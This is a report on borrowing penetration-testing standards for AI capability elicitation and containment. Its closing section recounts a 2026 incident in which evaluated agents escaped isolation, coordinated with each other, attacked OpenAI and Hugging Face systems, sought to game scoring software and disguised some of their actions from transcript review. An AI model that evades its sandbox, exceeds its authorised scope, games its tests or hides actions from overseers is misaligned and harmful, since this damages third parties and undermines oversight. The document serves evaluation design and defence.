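How useful an independent body's confirmation is depends on the body's access and expertise. A statement that an institute has received the details doesn't help readers judge whether the elicitation was adequate. The institute would help more by confirming the reported hours and number of techniques, trying to raise the score itself, and publishing the result without the method.

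## Penetration testing standards as a model for specifying effort

An institute can confirm that a developer did nine days of elicitation work, but it has no agreed scale for judging whether nine days was enough. Buyers of security tests have a similar problem. In a *penetration test*, the owner of a computer system authorises testers to attack it to find its weaknesses before criminals do. If the testers find nothing, the owner can't tell from that alone whether the system is secure or the testers didn't try very hard.

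Security professionals have written several kinds of standard to deal with this. Some list the steps a tester should follow. Others specify a realistic adversary and a minimum test duration, score the difficulty of each attack, or certify the testers.

### Steps, weeks and qualifications

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which a community of testers maintains, has seven phases, according to Nexus SecOps' *Penetration Testing Methodology*. The standard adds, for instance, a phase for modelling likely threats and one for what an attacker could do after getting in.

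A tester who follows either standard can show that she didn't skip a phase, but she could spend an hour or a month on discovery. NIST describes its guide as an overview of techniques, with their benefits and limitations, not a complete testing programme. The UK protocol's elicitation checklist also covers the steps but not how much effort to spend on each.

The European Union sets tighter rules for banks and other financial firms, following a European Central Bank (ECB) framework described in *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Testers imitate the attackers who pose a real threat to a particular firm, and they attack its live systems. The ECB lists 20 countries that have adopted the framework. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), significant institutions must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation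 guide under DORA* (2025).

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A test goes roughly like this:

1. The firm chooses which of its important functions to test, and the authority in charge approves the choice.
2. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks, and proposes scenarios.
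3. The firm picks at least three scenarios. At most one may involve an imagined future threat.
4. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report their progress at least weekly. The firm's own defenders don't know that a test is under way.
5. Within four weeks of finishing, the testers submit a report. They then replay the attack with the defenders, and the firm plans its repairs.

The Commission based the 12-week minimum on experience with TIBER-EU. Anyone can check whether a test lasted that long, but the duration doesn't determine how much work the testers do. Over 12 weeks, a team of three would put in 180 working days if they worked full time and 72 if they worked two days a week.

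The rules therefore also cover the testers' experience. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years in this kind of testing and at least two more members with two years each. The testers must supply at least five references from earlier assignments. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire people who don't qualify, if it takes and records measures against the extra risk. Private bodies also certify testers. CREST, for example, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers.

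EN 17640, a European standard for testing product security, comes closer to specifying a budget for effort. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it defines skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so a laboratory can plan a fixed-length evaluation.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators rate each attack by what an attacker would need to carry it out. The points in this table come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022):

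| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and use the weakness | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, 7 for up to two months, then 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month, and 19 beyond six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
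| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The evaluators add up the points to find the required *attack potential*, the scheme's term for an attacker's combined resources. A total of up to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything more is Beyond High.

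Suppose evaluators find a way to open an electronic door lock. The attack takes an expert three weeks, which scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise. It also requires a manual that the maker shares with installers under a confidentiality agreement (3), several days with an installed lock (4) and radio analysis equipment (4). The total is 21, which is rated High.

The lock fails if its maker claimed resistance to attackers with High potential, but passes if the maker claimed resistance only up to Moderate. In the second case, the weakness remains, but only a stronger attacker could use it.

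The same weakness would score at most 1 point if someone published a program that let anybody open the lock with a laptop in ten minutes. Under Common Criteria's methodology, freely distributed tools may remove the need for expertise.

The scheme's worked example concerns a terminal with a numeric code. The shortest codes have four different digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The system forbids 14 of these because they are sequences such as 3456, leaving 5,026. An attacker has to try half of them on average, and the terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. It requires no expertise, special knowledge or special equipment.

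The methodology gives this attack 1 point and treats it as too easy even for a Basic rating. But its own table gives 1 point for the time and another for the "easy" access the methodology assumes, for a total of 2, and the Basic range starts at 0. The error doesn't matter for a four-digit code, but one point can determine whether a certificate is granted when the total is 19 or 20.

### The same five factors for a language model

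Now suppose a team wants to find out how hard it is to make a language model find flaws in a large commercial program. The team succeeds after five weeks. It includes a security expert and an expert in building agents, uses only public documentation and an ordinary paid account, and writes its own scaffold. (This example is invented too.)

| Factor | Door lock | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks: 4 | Five weeks: 7 |
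| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Experts in two fields: 8 |
| Knowledge | Confidential manual: 3 | Public documentation: 0 |
| Access | Several days with an installed lock: 4 | Ordinary account: 0 |
| Equipment | Radio analysis equipment: 4 | Custom scaffold: 4 |
| Total | 21 (High) | 19 (Moderate) |

Expertise carries over best to capability elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute already distinguishes an attacker's skill in elicitation from knowledge of the subject, and Common Criteria would count these as two fields. But a security expert who corrects the agent every few minutes is doing part of the task. This matters because an evaluator wants to know what the model contributed, whereas the owner of a lock cares only whether it opens. The evaluator therefore has to record the help the expert gave both before and during the run.

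The elapsed-time factor in Common Criteria can be applied to capability elicitation if the evaluator records calendar time, staff hours and tokens separately. Elapsed time is a fair measure of human effort, but agents can work in parallel, so a hundred copies do a hundred hours of work in an hour. Tokens fit better under equipment, where Common Criteria already places computing power, with hundreds of linked PCs as an example of the specialised level. The four equipment levels are too coarse for token budgets, however, and a cost in money would be more precise.

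Knowledge of the target is a factor that fits language models less well. A lock's confidential manual may show an attacker where to look, but a language model's developer can't look up its abilities in the same way, so even the most secret documents might not help much. Some details would still be useful, such as which tools the model used in training.

The Common Criteria measure of access hardly applies to AI models. It scores how long an attacker needs undetected access to the product and how many copies he may ruin. A customer with a paid account and a thief with the model's weights would both score 0, although the thief can fine-tune the model and the customer perhaps can't. The three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe would be a better scale.

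The table also has no row for the role of chance in an attack. The basic model in Common Criteria excludes attacks that rely on unlikely events, though an evaluator may use them to justify a different rating. A language model may succeed in one attempt out of fifty, so a score for elicitation effort would need to include a success rate and a number of attempts.

Common Criteria warns that, even in its own field, the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for the technology. For language models, nobody has tested whether five weeks of work should score 7 points when expertise in two fields scores 8. An evaluator could usefully report effort under modified versions of the five headings, but the total of 19 has no established meaning there.

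### What elicitation guidance could borrow

None of the five elicitation documents uses a penetration testing standard as its template, and nobody seems to have fully worked out how to apply one to elicitation. Some work in the field does contain similar elements, though. The AI Security Institute's description of attackers overlaps with the Common Criteria factors. Charnock and colleagues attach a minimum number of working days to their access levels, much as the EU does for tests of banks. NIST's misuse draft mentions hiring penetration testers, but to find out how easily someone could steal a model's weights.

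A common scale for attackers would probably help most. NIST's misuse draft matches the test to an attacker, but describes attackers in words that two laboratories could interpret differently. With a common scale, one laboratory could state that attackers up to a certain level could not get a dangerous ability out of a model, and another could try to refute that claim at the same level. A developer might still declare a conveniently weak attacker. The EU limits this by having the authority approve the threat report before the attack starts.

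Under Common Criteria, when one resource can replace another, evaluators score the working combination that takes the least effort overall. If the team in the example took five weeks, but a later team could do the same in a day by spending $5,000 on tokens, the one-day route would determine the score. An elicitation report that gives only the effort the evaluators spent could make an ability look harder to reach than it is.

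Under the EU's rules, testers who get stuck may receive a *leg-up*, which is information or access that lets them continue the attack. The testers plan the leg-ups in advance, and the firm and the authority's test managers must approve any later changes. Leg-ups are a more disciplined version of giving an agent a hint to make up for a short test. An elicitation team could list its hints before it starts, then report the agent's score before and after each one.

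If applied to elicitation, the EU's requirement of five years' experience would exclude nearly everyone who builds agents professionally. Examinations would suit elicitation better. An examining body could give a team a password-locked model and measure how much of the hidden ability it recovers without the password. A good result would show only that the team can recover abilities that were hidden artificially, but a team that failed badly would be a poor choice for testing a dangerous model.

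A minimum duration is the easiest requirement to copy. The twelve-week minimum for bank tests is three times the 20 business days that the EU considers appropriate for most evaluations of general-purpose AI, and outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bank keeps operating during its test, while a developer may have to delay a release. Developers could reserve long tests for major models or begin them during training.

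Standard reports would help too. The ECB (2025) publishes guidance for writing the red team's report. That report is a basis for the replay with the defenders and for the repair plan. STREAM partly standardizes reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, but developers don't have to use it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Penetration testing standards may be of little use for elicitation. A penetration tester has a useful result after finding one way in, but an elicitation team that finds nothing may have to support a claim that the model lacks an ability, which is much harder.

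Common Criteria is a partial exception, because its certificates are also claims that exploitable vulnerabilities are absent. A product that passes the fourth of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis should resist every attacker with up to Moderate attack potential. To support such claims, evaluators search more widely at higher levels. At the first two levels, they are expected to know what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists. From the third level, they also search conference papers and university theses. From the fourth level, they also examine the design evidence, following a plan made in advance.

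Product evaluators can go through every interface and ask how an attacker might misuse it, because somebody designed the product and wrote the design down. Nobody designed a language model's abilities one by one, so an elicitation team has no equivalent list to work through. The team can honestly claim that it tried a stated set of methods with a stated amount of effort. To claim that attackers at a given level will fail, it also needs to forecast what attackers will think of.

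The claim would be easier to support if the field had a settled catalogue of elicitation techniques. Security testers have public databases of known flaws, and the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) asks evaluators to repeat their search of these databases if it was done 30 days or more before the final version of the evaluation's closing report. No comparable database lists elicitation techniques with the gain each one brings, and that gain may not carry over to the next model. Evaluators could still adopt a version of the 30-day rule by looking for new public scaffolds and prompts shortly before a release.

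Models also change faster than standards. Common Criteria's methodology had no major revision between 2017 and 2022. METR's estimated time horizons rose from a few minutes to about half a day in roughly three years. A standard that named particular scaffolds or token budgets could be out of date before it was finished. Requirements for roles, approvals and records stay current longer, and the four phases in NIST's 2008 guide still describe a sensible test.

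The incentives also differ. A bank that hires weak testers leaves itself exposed to theft, whereas a developer that hires weak elicitors gets a low score that may allow it to release the model, and much of any resulting harm falls on other people. DORA requires financial firms to use external testers for at least every third test, and a rule for elicitation would probably have to be stricter.

### Whether the standards work in their own field

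There is little evidence that these standards make penetration tests better. Nexus SecOps advises testers to cite at least one standard, partly to ensure the work is complete. But NIST doesn't claim completeness for its own guide, and a citation doesn't show how thoroughly the testers worked. The EU based its 12-week figure on practical experience, not on a comparison of shorter and longer tests.

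Detailed standards can be hard to use. Common Criteria (2025) published 263 pages of errata and interpretations for the scheme's 2022 edition. The scheme's users' forum, CCUF (2026), complained to the ISO working group responsible for the text that having to consult them made the 2022 edition complex and difficult to apply to current evaluations. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of one part, the catalogue of security functions. Specifying elicitation in the same detail could cause the same difficulty, and a team with a week to test a model can't spend two days working out what the rules mean.

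Researchers could test a standard by planting flaws in a system and comparing how many a team finds with and without the standard. Ordinary clients can't make this comparison, because they don't know how many flaws their systems contain. In elicitation, researchers can run a similar test with password-locked models, which are trained to hide a known capability unless the prompt includes a password.

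### Scope, permission and agents that leave the test

Before a penetration test, the testers and the client agree which systems are in scope and which are off limits, and the testers obtain written authorisation from the systems' owner. Rolling Thunder Security, summarising NIST's guide, calls this planning the most important phase. The EU's rules bar testers from including out-of-scope systems without authorisation and require them to have kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. The firm being tested can suspend the test if it threatens serious damage.

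In July 2026, AI agents went far outside the scope of their tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

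Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on the incident after six days at OpenAI's offices. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and some of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators wrote that the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

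Agents in one of the UK institute's own cyber tests also exceeded their permissions that year. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described other incidents involving the institute and Irregular as separate from its own.

A scope agreement works with human testers because they understand it and face consequences for breaking it. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Evaluators therefore can't rely on instructions to keep an agent in scope, so they have to build the limits into the sandbox and watch for attempts to get past them. Permission is also a problem, because OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own computers but not on Hugging Face's.

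Human testers also work more slowly than agents. The agents' main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The weekly progress reports the EU requires could have arrived after the damage was done. An evaluator with hundreds of agents running needs automatic alarms and somebody on duty who can stop every run at once.

Good elicitation can make containment harder. Evaluators remove safeguards so that refusals don't hide an ability, allow long runs and encourage the agent to keep trying. According to the investigators, one of the models involved was an internal OpenAI model that the company called "highly persistent". Faulty tasks also contributed, as many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given accidentally impossible tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines treat a broken task as a bug that lowers the score. With persistent agents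 it can also be a safety hazard, so evaluators should check that tasks are solvable before launching hundreds of runs.

The incident also showed that transcripts aren't always reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Reviewers should therefore have a second record that agents can't alter, such as network logs.

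OpenAI grouped its response under security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. The Decoder reported that METR had already urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

The elicitation documents are less specific about containment than the EU's rules for banks. The Network advises disabling unneeded internet access, and NIST advises using harmless stand-ins for some dangerous tasks, but the Network leaves instructions for building a sandbox to other texts.

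Disabling internet access would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents. Evaluators also need a plan for what to do after an escape. The EU's testers must remove any back doors and malware they leave and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. Evaluators whose agents escape may owe the same to an organisation that did not know about the test, so they need to decide beforehand who will contact it and how quickly.
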